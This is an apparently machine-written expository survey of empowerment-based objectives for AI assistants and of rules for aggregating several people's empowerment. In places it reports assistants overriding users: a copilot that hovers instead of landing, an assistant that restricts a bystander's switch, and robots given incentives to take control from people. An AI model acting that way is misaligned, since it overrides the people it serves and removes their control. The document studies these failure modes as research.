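# Combining the Empowerment of Several People in One Assistance Objective

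## Measuring what a person can still do, and why a second person changes the problem

Assistance, in artificial intelligence research, is the problem of building an agent that acts on behalf of somebody else, the user. The designer of such an assistant has to write an objective, a number for the assistant to make as large as possible. Ideally, this number would measure how well things go for the user, as the user would judge it, but the assistant rarely knows that. It can try to infer the user's goal from their behavior, or it can protect the user's ability to reach whatever the goal turns out to be. An objective that protects this ability is goal-agnostic, meaning that the assistant can pursue it without knowing or inferring what the user wants. The best-known goal-agnostic objectives are based on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens later, and nearly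 all of them cover one person. But an assistant in a home, a hospital ward or an office affects several people, so its designer must decide how to combine their empowerment into one number.

The argument for not inferring a person's goal starts with how inference can fail. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks on a grid and an assistant that could move the blocks. An assistant that inferred the person's destination always succeeded when it chose between two candidates that included the true one. When every cell was a candidate and the person started in the center, it succeeded half the time. In the failed trials, it guessed wrong and moved a block onto the real destination. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal, and they stayed stuck until time ran out. An assistant that maximized empowerment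 succeeded in every trial. However, the person needed 4.8 steps on average, against 1.9 with an assistant that knew the goal, so maximizing empowerment is slower when good information about the goal is available.

### Empowerment, effective empowerment and choice

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the measure as a general-purpose drive for animals and robots. One of their examples is the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Counting moves is too crude, though, because different moves can have the same result and one move can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated actions as a message and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end. Mutual information, I(A; S′), is the average amount that the later state S′ reveals about the actions A. It depends on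 how often the person takes each action. Empowerment is the highest value it can reach over all such frequencies p(a), which engineers call the capacity of a channel:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state and A is a fixed-length sequence of actions. In the original version, S′ is the reading of the agent's sensors, so influence that the agent cannot perceive is not counted. Work on assistance mostly defines S′ as the state of the world instead.

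Empowerment is measured in bits. If every action has a certain result, a person who can bring about k different outcomes has log2(k) bits. A person facing four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, three outcomes remain and the figure drops to about 1.58. Unreliable results also lower empowerment. A light switch that always works gives 1 bit, one that does the opposite a tenth of the time gives about 0.53, and one that does the opposite half the time gives none. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from one door to two adds one bit, the same as going from 64 to 128.

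The action frequencies that achieve the maximum in the formula do not predict behavior. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out that they differ from the frequencies with which an empowerment-driven agent acts. Effective empowerment drops the maximization and computes the same information using the person's assumed behavior. Someone who picks among the four doors at random has 2 bits on either measure. Someone who uses only two of them, equally often, has 1 bit of effective empowerment, and someone who always takes the same door has 0 bits, even though the other three are open. Effective empowerment is much easier to estimate, because samples of behavior are enough, but it rates a person with fixed habits as powerless.

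Choice is a simpler measure still. It is the number, or the variety, of states a person can reach within a set time. The person with four doors has a choice of four. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) note in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that this kind of measure looks only at a person's states and ignores their actions. This matters when someone else controls where the person goes. A passenger whose driver picks one of four stations at random can also reach four states, but has zero empowerment.

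None of these measures depends on whether the outcomes matter to anybody. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, constructed a case where an assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore blocks all of a person's goals. The person has four possible goals and three time steps. Under one policy, the assistant makes all four goals attainable, which yields 13 distinguishable histories (any goal at any step, or none), or about 3.7 bits of empowerment. Under the other, it blocks every goal and gives the person a board of seven toggles to flip, which yields eight options per step and 9 bits over the three steps. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this problem by measuring power through the goals a person could attain.

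### One user: from a spacecraft to a code editor

Du and colleagues gave their assistant the reward R_original + c · E(s), where R_original is the ordinary task reward, E(s) is the user's empowerment, and c is a weight. Computing the capacity that defines empowerment takes too long while a person is at the controls, so they simulated ten short random futures from the current state and used the variance of the end positions as a rough proxy. Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a marked site, with a copilot that could not see the site. Players landed successfully in 17% of attempts with an ordinary copilot. With a copilot that was also rewarded for empowerment, and had learned to steady the craft, they succeeded in 33%.

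That gain came with a weight of 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and Du and colleagues concede that an assistant that mostly pursues empowerment can prevent landing. A better estimate of empowerment would not necessarily fix this, because landing, which the player wants, reduces the number of places the craft can still reach. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from family life. Having a child leaves a family with fewer holidays to choose from, but nobody wants an assistant that gets in the way for that reason.

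Myers and colleagues replaced the variance proxy with effective empowerment, which they estimated by contrastive learning. A neural network learns to distinguish the future that followed a given moment from futures that followed other moments. They compute one score with knowledge of the person's action and one without it, and use the difference as the assistant's reward. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant and a simulated cook scored 91, compared with 5 for Du's method and 69 for an assistant acting at random. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the user's average reward. The proof assumes that what users want is spread evenly over all possible states. This assumption fails for the toggle board, where most of the reachable states are of no use to anyone. They did not test the method on real people.

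*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) later applied empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. The method cuts existing programs at random points and uses a language model to judge how predictable the next stretch is. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold, then stop. Typing predictable text conveys little information, so the assistant writes that part and leaves the next real decision to the programmer. In a double-blind study, 78% of 18 participants preferred this assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions had a length cap. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The stopping rule uses a one-sample estimate of an upper bound on effective empowerment, so the study is better evidence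 for the rule than for the objective that inspired it. All the tasks were competitive programming problems.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates an agent's effective empowerment from the text of its interactions and finds that it correlates strongly with the agent's success on tasks. A high score shows that the agent is capable, but it doesn't measure what the user can still do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, examined the effect on users. It found severe disempowerment in only a small percentage of conversations, though at the present scale of use thousands of potentially disempowering interactions still occur every day.

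### Several people, one number

Suppose now that n people share an environment with the assistant. Write h for any one of them and E_h(s) for that person's value in state s, on whichever measure the designer has picked. An aggregation rule F turns the n values into one number, and the assistant chooses its policy, π_A, to make the expected total over time as large as possible:

maximize over π_A the expected value of Σ_t γ^t · F(E_1(s_t), …, E_n(s_t))

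The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. F can be a sum, a product, a minimum or a weighted function. When not everyone can gain, the choice of F determines who loses.

The formula applies F at every step and then adds up the results, but a designer could instead add up each person's values first and apply F to the totals. Yang and colleagues mention but do not study an objective of this second form, the user's total plus λ times the total of a bystander (a person who acts in the same environment but whom the assistant does not serve). The order matters for a minimum but not for a sum. If two people take turns having 2 bits and none, the minimum is zero at every step, but their undiscounted totals over any even number of steps are equal and positive.

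Myers and colleagues remark that their single human can equally stand for all the agents other than the assistant. Treating everybody as one large person in this way, instead of choosing F, is also a choice of rule. It is a blunt one because the joint figure doesn't show how empowerment is divided. A group that jointly commands 4 bits might be two people with 2 bits each, or one person with 4 and another with none.

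Whatever the rule, the assistant cannot raise the values one at a time, because E_h depends on what everyone else does, including the assistant. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one changes the lamp. Anna is upstairs and Ben is downstairs. As long as Ben leaves his switch alone, Anna decides whether the lamp is on, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If Ben flips his switch at random, she has none, although her own switch still works. An assistant that maximizes only Anna's empowerment will tape Ben's switch down, which leaves Ben with none.

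The staircase also shows that, with two people, the same F can give quite different results depending on how each person's empowerment is measured. If we compute each person's capacity assuming the other stays still, each gets 1 bit. The total is then 2 bits, although the lamp is either on or off and so can carry only 1 bit about the two of them together. If we instead compute effective empowerment for both from the same assumed behavior, with the two acting independently, the total can never exceed 1 bit, and it is zero if both flip at random.

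Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, put this dependence in general form. They borrow the interference channel from telecommunications, where several transmitters each have their own receiver and disturb one another's signals. Each agent's actions add noise to the other agents' channels, which lowers their capacity. In a simulation of two agents joined by a tendon, each maximizing its own empowerment, the stronger agent came to dominate the other, but agents of comparable strength cooperated. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* also reports that interacting with an unpredictable agent lowers one's own empowerment, so agents that maximize empowerment avoid collisions with each other. This is a concern for an assistant, which could empower one person by restricting other people's options to make them more predictable.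 Other actions, such as clearing a blocked corridor, can help everyone affected.

Older work on assisting several people combines their rewards. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives each person a private reward function, which the assistant infers from demonstrations. The assistant then maximizes a welfare function of these rewards, such as their sum or minimum. People can therefore pull the compromise their way by acting as though they like something more than they do. The paper adapts a theorem by Allan Gibbard to show that, when demonstrations matter little in themselves, a deterministic procedure can prevent such manipulation only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. A follow-up under the same title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem by making people lose reward when they give false demonstrations.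 A goal-agnostic assistant doesn't ask people what they want, so they have no stated preferences to exaggerate, although effective empowerment still depends on observed behavior, which they can alter. It also measures everyone's empowerment in bits, whereas one version of the reward game has to assume that everyone's rewards add up to the same total. But a bit may not be worth the same to two people, since 2 bits might be four rooms for one and two toggles for the other.

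## Sum, product, minimum and weights worked through in a small model

Suppose for now that a bit is worth the same to everyone. The designer still has to choose the aggregation rule F, and the simplest candidates are these:

- The sum adds up everyone's bits.
- The weighted sum does the same after multiplying each person's bits by a fixed weight.
- The product multiplies everyone's bits together. Economists call it the Nash product, after John Nash's work on bargaining.
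- The minimum is the number of bits that the worst-off person has, whoever that is. Maximizing it is the maximin rule, best known from the philosopher John Rawls.
- Leximin is the minimum with a tie-breaker for cases where the worst-off person does equally well either way.

The two examples below were invented for illustration. One is about who loses when not everyone can gain, and the other is about whether the assistant acts at all.

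### Three ways to share out a building

An assistant controls the doors, lifts and machines in a building where A, B and C work, and must choose one of three arrangements. In the lopsided arrangement, A and B can each produce 128 different outcomes, while C can produce only one. The intermediate arrangement gives A and B 32 options each and C four. The equal arrangement gives everyone eight. Each option leads to its outcome with certainty, so a person with k options has log2(k) bits of empowerment.

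| Arrangement | Options of A, B, C | Bits of A, B, C | Sum of options | Sum of bits | Product of bits | Minimum of bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 128, 128, 1 | 7, 7, 0 | 257 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 32, 32, 4 | 5, 5, 2 | 68 | 12 | 50 | 2 |
| Equal | 8, 8, 8 | 3, 3, 3 | 24 | 9 | 27 | 3 |

An assistant that maximizes the sum, whether of options or bits, chooses the lopsided arrangement, which is a case of minority sacrifice. Compared with the intermediate arrangement, C loses its only 2 bits, but A and B gain 2 each, so the total rises by 2. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about rewards, noting that a sum ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4).

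The product is highest in the intermediate arrangement. The lopsided arrangement leaves someone with zero bits, so its product is zero. When everyone has more than zero bits, the comparison depends on proportional changes. Moving from the intermediate to the equal arrangement would raise C's bits by half but cut A's and B's by two fifths each, which would multiply the product by 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.54.

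Using the minimum leads to the equal arrangement, which doubles C's options from four to eight and reduces A's and B's from 32 to eight each. The result would be the same even if A and B each had a million options to lose.

A sum can also fail to favor a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two groups value three alternatives at (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). All three have the same sum, so the choice may be left to chance, but the product and the minimum are both highest for the middle one.

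The designer could give C more weight. With a weight w on C's bits and 1 on everyone else's, the three arrangements score 14, 10 + 2w and 6 + 3w. The intermediate arrangement overtakes the lopsided one once w exceeds 2, and the equal arrangement overtakes the intermediate one once w exceeds 4. Between these points, changing w doesn't change which arrangement scores highest, so the designer has to know the numbers in advance to predict a weight's effect. The weight also protects only C. If the assistant could just as easily take away B's options, giving (7, 0, 7), that arrangement would score 7 + 7w and beat the other three for every w above 1.

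Fan and colleagues observed both problems in simulations. They trained a taxi to serve several routes and searched for the weights that did best on the product. This method produced the highest total and the lowest product of all those they tried, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. In another simulation, an agent that maximized a weighted sum collected gold and gems but tended to neglect swords. When they raised the value of swords, it collected swords and ignored gems. An agent trained on the product kept roughly the same mix throughout.

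One remedy is to weight people by rank instead of by name. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the generalized Gini function, which sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives the lowest value the largest weight. In the building, a weight of w on whoever is worst off gives the same thresholds of 2 and 4, and B now has the same protection as C.

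Another way to move between the extremes is the generalized mean, which Fan and colleagues use to connect the sum, the product and the minimum:

M_p = ((E_1^p + … + E_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 it ranks arrangements as the sum does, near p = 0 as the product does, and for very negative p as the minimum does. In the building, the intermediate arrangement ranks first for every p from about −2 to about 0.7, so the designer would not have to choose p precisely.

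### Adding bits is the same as multiplying options

Because log2(a) + log2(b) = log2(a × b), the sum of people's bits is the logarithm of the product of their numbers of options. The lopsided arrangement has 14 bits in total, and 128 × 128 × 1 is 2^14. A rule that multiplies numbers of options therefore ranks arrangements in the same order as the sum of bits, even though it resembles the Nash product. C's single option only multiplies the total by 1, whereas C's 0 bits make a product of bits 0.

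A designer who treats everybody as one large person can end up with this rule without intending to. If two people don't affect each other, they can jointly bring about 64 states under both (64, 1) and (8, 8), so counting joint states gives the two cases the same score. This arithmetic is reasonable for a single person, since someone with eight options at work and eight unrelated ones at home can choose among 64 combinations. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes it an axiom that a person's bits add up in this way. But if the two sets of options belong to different people, neither person can choose among all 64 combinations.

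A sum also lets many small gains outweigh one large loss. Going from 14 options to 15 adds about 0.1 bits. If 71 people make this gain while one person falls from 128 options to one, the sum goes up. Giving that person a weight of 10 only raises the number of people needed to 704.

The product never allows the fall from 7 bits to zero, however many people gain. But if the person keeps 1 bit, gains by 76 people who each go from 14 options to 15 make up for the loss, compared with 61 under the sum. The protection at zero also disappears if the designer adds a small constant to every value, as Fan and colleagues do in their experiments to keep the logarithms finite. With a constant of 0.01 bits, 255 such gains outweigh the loss of all 7 bits. The minimum forbids the trade for any number of people. Later sections cover an experiment by Yang and colleagues with a summed objective and the exponential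 rule of Heitzig and Potham, which limits such trades.

### What each rule assumes about comparing people

All of this assumed that a bit means as much to A as to C. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory to automatic control and identifies which comparisons between people each rule requires.

The sum requires comparable gains, because it treats one more bit for A as making up for one less for C. A weighted sum requires the same, with the weights as exchange rates. The minimum only requires knowing who is worse off, not by how much. It gives the same result whether the designer counts options or bits, since both put people in the same order. The product doesn't require a common scale. If A's bits are really worth ten times as much as everyone else's, every arrangement's product grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same.

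This makes the product attractive when a bit is worth more to one person than to another, but only if a bit's worth stays fixed for each person. If the assistant can swap a person's useful options for useless ones, the worth of that person's bits changes, and no aggregation rule can detect the change.

The product also needs a worst-case benchmark from which to measure everyone's gains. If that benchmark is zero bits, which seems the natural choice, the result depends on how much of people's lives the measure covers. Suppose A, B and C each have five more bits of choice outside the building, which the assistant cannot affect. Including them turns the three arrangements into (12, 12, 5), (10, 10, 7) and (8, 8, 8), with products of 720, 700 and 512. The most lopsided arrangement now has the highest product, while the arrangements with the highest sum and the highest minimum are the same as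 before. It is debatable whether the new result is wrong, since C still has some choice elsewhere. But a designer who relies on the product to keep a minority from being sacrificed should measure only the options that the assistant controls.

Hall and colleagues compare the three rules in a simulated network where a server divides its transmitting power among three people watching video. The sum gave all the power to the viewers who could use it most efficiently and left the others with none. The product gave everyone equal power. The minimum brought frame rates closer to equal, no matter how much power the viewer with the worst connection used.

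None of these rules rewards equality for its own sake. Hall and colleagues warn against directly optimizing an inequality index such as the Gini index, because doing so can favor an outcome that is worse for everybody. For example, the index is better for costs of (3, 3) than for costs of (1, 2), even though both people's costs are higher. Similarly, an assistant that minimized inequality in people's empowerment could eliminate it by locking everyone in.

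### Gridlock in a one-lane corridor

Two people stand at opposite ends of a corridor that is wide enough for only one, and the assistant controls the gates. While both gates stay shut, each person has 2 bits of empowerment. If the assistant lets one person through, that person has 3 bits from then on. The other has 1 bit for the k steps it takes to clear the corridor, and 3 bits after that. Both people end up with more than the 2 bits they have with the gates shut, so an assistant that never opens a gate causes gridlock.

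The assistant applies F at every step and adds up the results with a discount factor γ of 0.9. A value of v at every step forever is worth v/(1 − γ), or 10v. A value of u for k steps followed by v forever is worth

10 × (u × (1 − γ^k) + v × γ^k)

The expression in brackets is a weighted average of "during" and "afterwards", with weight γ^k on "afterwards". The assistant opens a gate if this average exceeds the value of waiting.

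| Rule | Waiting | During the k steps | Afterwards | Opens a gate if | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 + 2γ^k > 4 | no limit |
| Product of bits | 4 | 3 | 9 | 3 + 6γ^k > 4 | 17 |
| Minimum of bits | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 2γ^k > 2 | 6 |

With the minimum, the assistant lets someone through only if γ^k > 1/2, so k must be less than ln 2 / ln(1/0.9), which is about 6.6. With the product, γ^k must exceed 1/6, so k must be less than ln 6 / ln(1/0.9), or just over 17. With the sum, the assistant always lets someone through. If clearing the corridor takes seven steps, an assistant that maximizes the minimum keeps both people waiting forever to avoid giving one of them 1 bit less empowerment for those seven steps.

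The sum gives a good result partly because the numbers chosen keep the total at 4 while one person passes. If the waiting person had only half a bit of empowerment during the passage, the total would drop to 3.5, and the sum would also lead to gridlock once k exceeded 15. The limit on k would fall to 10 for the product and 4 for the minimum.

Hall and colleagues note that a product and its logarithm rank outcomes identically at a single moment but can lead to different behavior when summed over time. In the corridor, the largest acceptable k is 17 for the product, 14 for its square root and 12 for its logarithm. Logarithms are commonly used for numerical convenience, but switching to them makes this assistant more hesitant.

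Gridlock becomes rarer when the assistant gives the future more weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limits rise to 68 steps for the minimum and 178 for the product. A longer horizon in the measure of empowerment also helps. The waiting person has only 1 bit because the measure is based on short action sequences, which end before the corridor is clear. If the sequences were five steps longer, the places beyond the corridor would come within reach about five steps sooner, so the drop would last roughly k − 5 steps. An assistant using the minimum would then let someone through for k up to about 11. With a horizon well beyond k, the drop would almost vanish. But the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so designers have a practical reason to keep the horizon short.

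Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, expect a similar standstill when there are dozens of objectives. Almost any action leaves at least one objective worse off than doing nothing would, so under a strict maximin rule "no action" would be chosen most of the time. If each of 30 people has an independent 10% chance of losing something from a given action, the chance that nobody loses is about 4%. Their argument concerns a minimum over changes, which gives everybody a veto. A minimum over levels, as in the corridor, gives a veto only to the person who is or would become the worst off, so it is less prone to standstill. As a compromise, they add up transformed values, with ln(x + 1) for a gain of x and 1 − e^x for a loss of x. It then takes 14 people gaining 3 each to outweigh one person's loss of 3,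 so the assistant can still act when enough people benefit.

### When nobody can help the worst-off person

The minimum has another weakness, which appears even without a delay. Suppose a fourth person, D, is asleep in the building and has 0 bits of empowerment whatever the assistant does. The minimum is then zero in all three arrangements, and it is also zero if the assistant locks A, B and C in their rooms. Including one person whom the assistant cannot empower therefore removes the rule's protection for everyone else. The product has the same defect, because D's zero makes it zero in every case.

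Leximin solves this problem. As defined in *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a paper on fair machine learning, it first keeps only the alternatives with the highest minimum. Among those, it keeps the ones with the highest second-lowest value, and it continues up the ranks until one alternative is left or no further rank separates those that remain. With D included, the values in bits, sorted from lowest to highest, are (0, 0, 7, 7) for the lopsided arrangement, (0, 2, 5, 5) for the intermediate one and (0, 3, 3, 3) for the equal one. All three tie on the lowest value, and the equal arrangement wins because it has the highest second-lowest value.

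Leximin is otherwise as strict as the minimum. Under it, A and B still give up 2 bits each so that C gains 1, and nobody would get through the corridor if clearing it took seven steps. It is also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a noisy estimate gives D 0.01 bits under a plan that leaves A, B and C with 1 bit each. Both the minimum and leximin rank that plan above the equal arrangement, because D's 0.01 bits take priority over any effect on the others. Estimates of empowerment usually rest on samples, so errors of this size are to be expected.

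### Why nonlinear rules are harder to optimize than sums

The research on this comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. This research is about combining the rewards of several people or goals, not their empowerment, so it applies to assistants only as far as the same mathematics holds for empowerment.

A sum needs no new method, because the designer can add up the people's rewards at each step and run a standard algorithm on the total. A nonlinear rule applied at every step, as in the corridor, is hardly more difficult. Hall and colleagues show that such a rule turns every combination of state and action into one fixed number. If the designer knows how the environment works, a linear program finds the best policy under any such rule. Using empowerment as the reward complicates this, even for a sum, because a person's empowerment depends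 on the assistant's behavior. The number for a state is therefore not fixed until the assistant has a policy.

The main difficulties start when the designer applies F to people's totals over time. There is a good reason to do so, because it lets people take turns. In one of Hall and colleagues' examples, two agents face a task twice. Doing it alone has a cost of 10 for the agent who does it, and sharing it has a cost of 8 for each. A rule that minimizes the highest cost at each step makes them share both times, for a total of 16 each. Applied to the totals, the same rule makes them alternate, for a total of 10 each. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) reports similar turn-taking in a simulated game in which some agents must do costly cleaning work. When the objective was the lowest individual reward, an automated research system arrived at policies that rotated the cleaning. When the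 objective was the sum, the policies had fixed roles, and a few agents cleaned for all the others.

But most of these algorithms assume that the best way to continue depends only on the present state. When the objective uses each person's total reward, the best action also depends on past rewards, which a standard policy ignores. In an example from Siddique, Li and Cao, two people have received (10, 0) so far, and the agent can now add (0, 10) or (5, 5). If only future rewards count, (5, 5) has the higher minimum. If past rewards are included, (0, 10) is better because it brings both people to 10, while (5, 5) leaves them at 15 and 5.

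An agent that ignores past rewards can do much worse. Fan and colleagues describe a case in which one of n people, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1, and the agent must then choose one person to leave out while everyone else receives 1. An agent that remembers who was rewarded first leaves that person out, so everyone ends up with 1. An agent without memory chooses the right person with probability 1/n. Otherwise, the person it leaves out ends up with nothing, so the product is zero.

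The usual fix is to add each person's running total to the state. Hall and colleagues do this, as do Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. Standard algorithms then work again, but they have to learn what to do for every combination of totals, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of people.

When the result depends on chance, the designer can apply F to what actually happens or to each person's expected empowerment. If the assistant in the building draws lots to decide which of the three people will have no options, while the other two get 7 bits each, everyone can expect 14/3, or about 4.7 bits. The minimum of these expectations is higher than the 3 bits of the equal arrangement, and their product is about 102, compared with 50 for the intermediate arrangement. The minimum and product rules therefore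 favor the lottery when applied to expectations, even though it is certain to leave one person with no options, but they give it a value of zero when applied to outcomes.

Researchers disagree about which version is right. Fan and colleagues evaluate outcomes because evaluating expectations can make a policy look fair even when it is unfair every time. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment*, Siddique and colleagues object that evaluating outcomes cannot guarantee fair treatment, and they argue for expectations. However, their method with running totals maximizes the average value of the outcomes, which is Fan's objective, and the two objectives coincide only in special cases, such as when nothing is random. For an assistant that controls people's options, Fan's position seems safer, since a person who does badly by chance may not get another chance.

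Evaluating expectations is at least computationally easier. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that maximizing the lowest expected total is a linear program if the environment is known. The problem also amounts to finding the right weights for a weighted sum, but those weights are not enough to determine the best policy. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The right weights are equal, and an agent that maximizes the equally weighted sum may choose (3, 0) every time, which leaves one person with nothing. The best policy chooses (3, 0) and (0, 3) with equal probability, so that each person can expect 1.5 per step. Park and colleagues solve this by adding a small reward for acting randomly.

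Evaluating outcomes is much harder. Fan and colleagues prove that, for the product, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy unless P = NP, even in a deterministic environment. The proof starts from the problem of dividing indivisible goods among several people, which is already known to be this hard, and turns it into a sequence of decisions in which the agent hands out one item at a time. Learning is also harder. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound on what an agent loses while it learns to maximize the product, and this bound grows as (H/2)^n for n people and episodes of H steps. Part of that growth reflects scale, because a product of n totals, each up to H, can be as large as H^n.

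Trained agents also fall short of the rule they are meant to follow. In a harvesting simulation with four crops, Siddique and colleagues trained three standard algorithms on the Gini rule from *Inference-Time Policy Alignment*. One of them raised the reward from the most neglected crop from practically zero to 52, while the total reward fell from 700 to 483. The other two still earned practically zero reward from at least one crop, as they had when trained on the sum. The method in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment*, which adjusts a finished policy, earned at most 0.22 from the most neglected crop.

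Frequent replanning can undo a fair plan too. Hall and colleagues simulated households that share a power grid, with a controller that plans ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Under the minimum, the plan gave one household no grid energy at first and made up for it later. If every new plan starts the same way, that household may never be compensated. When a power line's capacity was cut, the worst-affected household bore more of the burden under the minimum than under the sum, although the plans had spread the burden across everyone.

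## Weighing several parties' empowerment in game companions and crowd robots

An early attempt to put several parties' empowerment into one objective came from video games. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion that helps the player of a game. Designers usually script such characters or give them fixed goals, which fails when a game generates levels or rules that nobody planned for. Guckelsberger and colleagues instead gave the companion an objective that refers only to options and influence. It is a weighted sum of three terms, and one of the parties it counts is the assistant itself:

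α_P · E_P + α_C · E_C + α_T · E_T

Each turn, the companion takes the action with the highest expected value of this sum. E_P is the player's empowerment and E_C is the companion's own. E_T is transfer empowerment, the most information that the companion's actions can carry about what the player later perceives. Guckelsberger and colleagues called the principle coupled empowerment maximization. They chose weights of 0.5 for the player, 0.2 for the companion and 0.3 for transfer through experiments.

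They tested it in a small dungeon game. The player, the companion and the enemies take turns, and each can move one step, shoot or do nothing. Enemies always chase or shoot whoever is closest. The player and the companion perceive only what is within two steps of them, along with their own position, direction and health. The companion computes empowerment over sequences of two actions.

### What each term does in the dungeon

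When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy for any values of α_C and α_T, as long as α_P was above zero. With α_P at zero, it would have had no reason to do so, because its sensors do not register the player's health.

The transfer term keeps the companion nearby. A narrow corridor lowers the companion's own empowerment, E_C, because moving sideways achieves nothing there. A companion that maximized only E_C would therefore stay in the middle of a room while the player walked on to the next. With the transfer weight α_T at 0.3 or more, the companion followed. At close range, the player's term pushes the companion away, because a companion standing directly in front of the player takes away a move. Together, the terms led the companion to stay diagonally next to the player, close but not in the way.

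Guckelsberger and colleagues had to make two changes to get sensible behavior. The first was to make actions less reliable as a character's health falls. In most games, a character with one health point left can do as much as a healthy one, so injuries do not reduce empowerment until the character dies. Without this change, the companion therefore protected the player only if it looked more steps ahead than the player had health points. With it, an action succeeds with probability h/h_max, where h is the character's current health and h_max its maximum, and otherwise has the same effect as doing nothing.

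The second change, which concerned trust, excluded from the calculation any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. Previously, the companion assumed that all of the player's actions were equally likely, including shooting it, so it tended to stay out of the player's line of fire.

In the last scenario, one enemy threatened the companion while another threatened the player. When the player had health to spare, the companion dodged first and let the player take a hit. It then killed the player's attacker and finally its own attacker. When the player had only one health point left, the companion saved the player and died.

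This sacrifice follows from the weights. If the player dies, E_P and E_T both fall to zero, which leaves 0.2 × E_C. If the companion dies, E_C and E_T fall to zero, which leaves 0.5 × E_P. The companion should therefore give itself up whenever the player's empowerment, in bits, is more than 0.4 times its own. The designer intended this minority sacrifice, since the party that loses everything is software.

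By the same arithmetic, if two players have equal weights and the companion can save only one, it saves the one with more bits of empowerment. Under the health rule, injured players have fewer bits, so the companion would tend to abandon the player who was already hurt. Guckelsberger and colleagues tested the companion with only one player, so this case didn't come up.

Their evidence is qualitative, consisting of maps of empowerment values and videos of a few hand-built scenes. They did not test the companion with human players or compare it with another method. They acknowledge that the weights might not suit another game, and suggest either tuning them through automated play or giving the player's empowerment strict priority. A follow-up, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), turned the companion into an enemy by making it lower the player's empowerment while raising its own.

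### Three kinds of empowerment in place of Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed similar quantities as a general guide for robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot, in order of priority, to keep people from harm, to obey them and to protect itself. Salge and Polani argued that robots could not reliably interpret a word like "harm", and that people also disagree about what it means. Language models have since weakened the argument about robots' ability to interpret such words, but people still disagree about their meaning.

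In their proposal, the person's empowerment replaces the first law and the robot's own empowerment replaces the third. In one of their simulations, a laser beam stops a person from passing but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximizes the person's empowerment will block the beam. The robot has a reason to do this only when the person is close enough for the beam to restrict them.

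Transfer empowerment, which replaces the second law, runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, the reverse of the companion's version. A robot can increase it by staying where the person can affect it and by reacting consistently, so that the person can learn to direct it. Salge and Polani preferred this direction because two parties cannot both fully control the same thing, such as where the robot stands. Rewarding a robot for its influence over a person therefore gives it a reason to take control away from them. The dungeon companion has this incentive, since blocking and shooting the player both affect what the player perceives.

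Salge and Polani also considered how to combine the three. Under a strict ranking like Asimov's, the robot would maximize only the person's empowerment, because almost every action changes it slightly and the lower-ranked quantities would never affect the choice. Leximin has a similar problem with small measurement errors. In Salge and Polani's example, a robot can either scratch one person or allow every robot on Earth to be destroyed, and a strict ranking would make it allow the destruction. A weighted sum can avoid this result, but they saw no obvious way to choose weights that aren't arbitrary.

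They conjectured that a long enough time horizon would make the weights unnecessary. People build robots to extend their own options, so a robot that looked far enough ahead would protect itself and respond to people because both serve human empowerment. A longer horizon might settle how to weigh a robot against a person, but it does not help weigh two people against each other, because Anna's options are not merely a means to Ben's.

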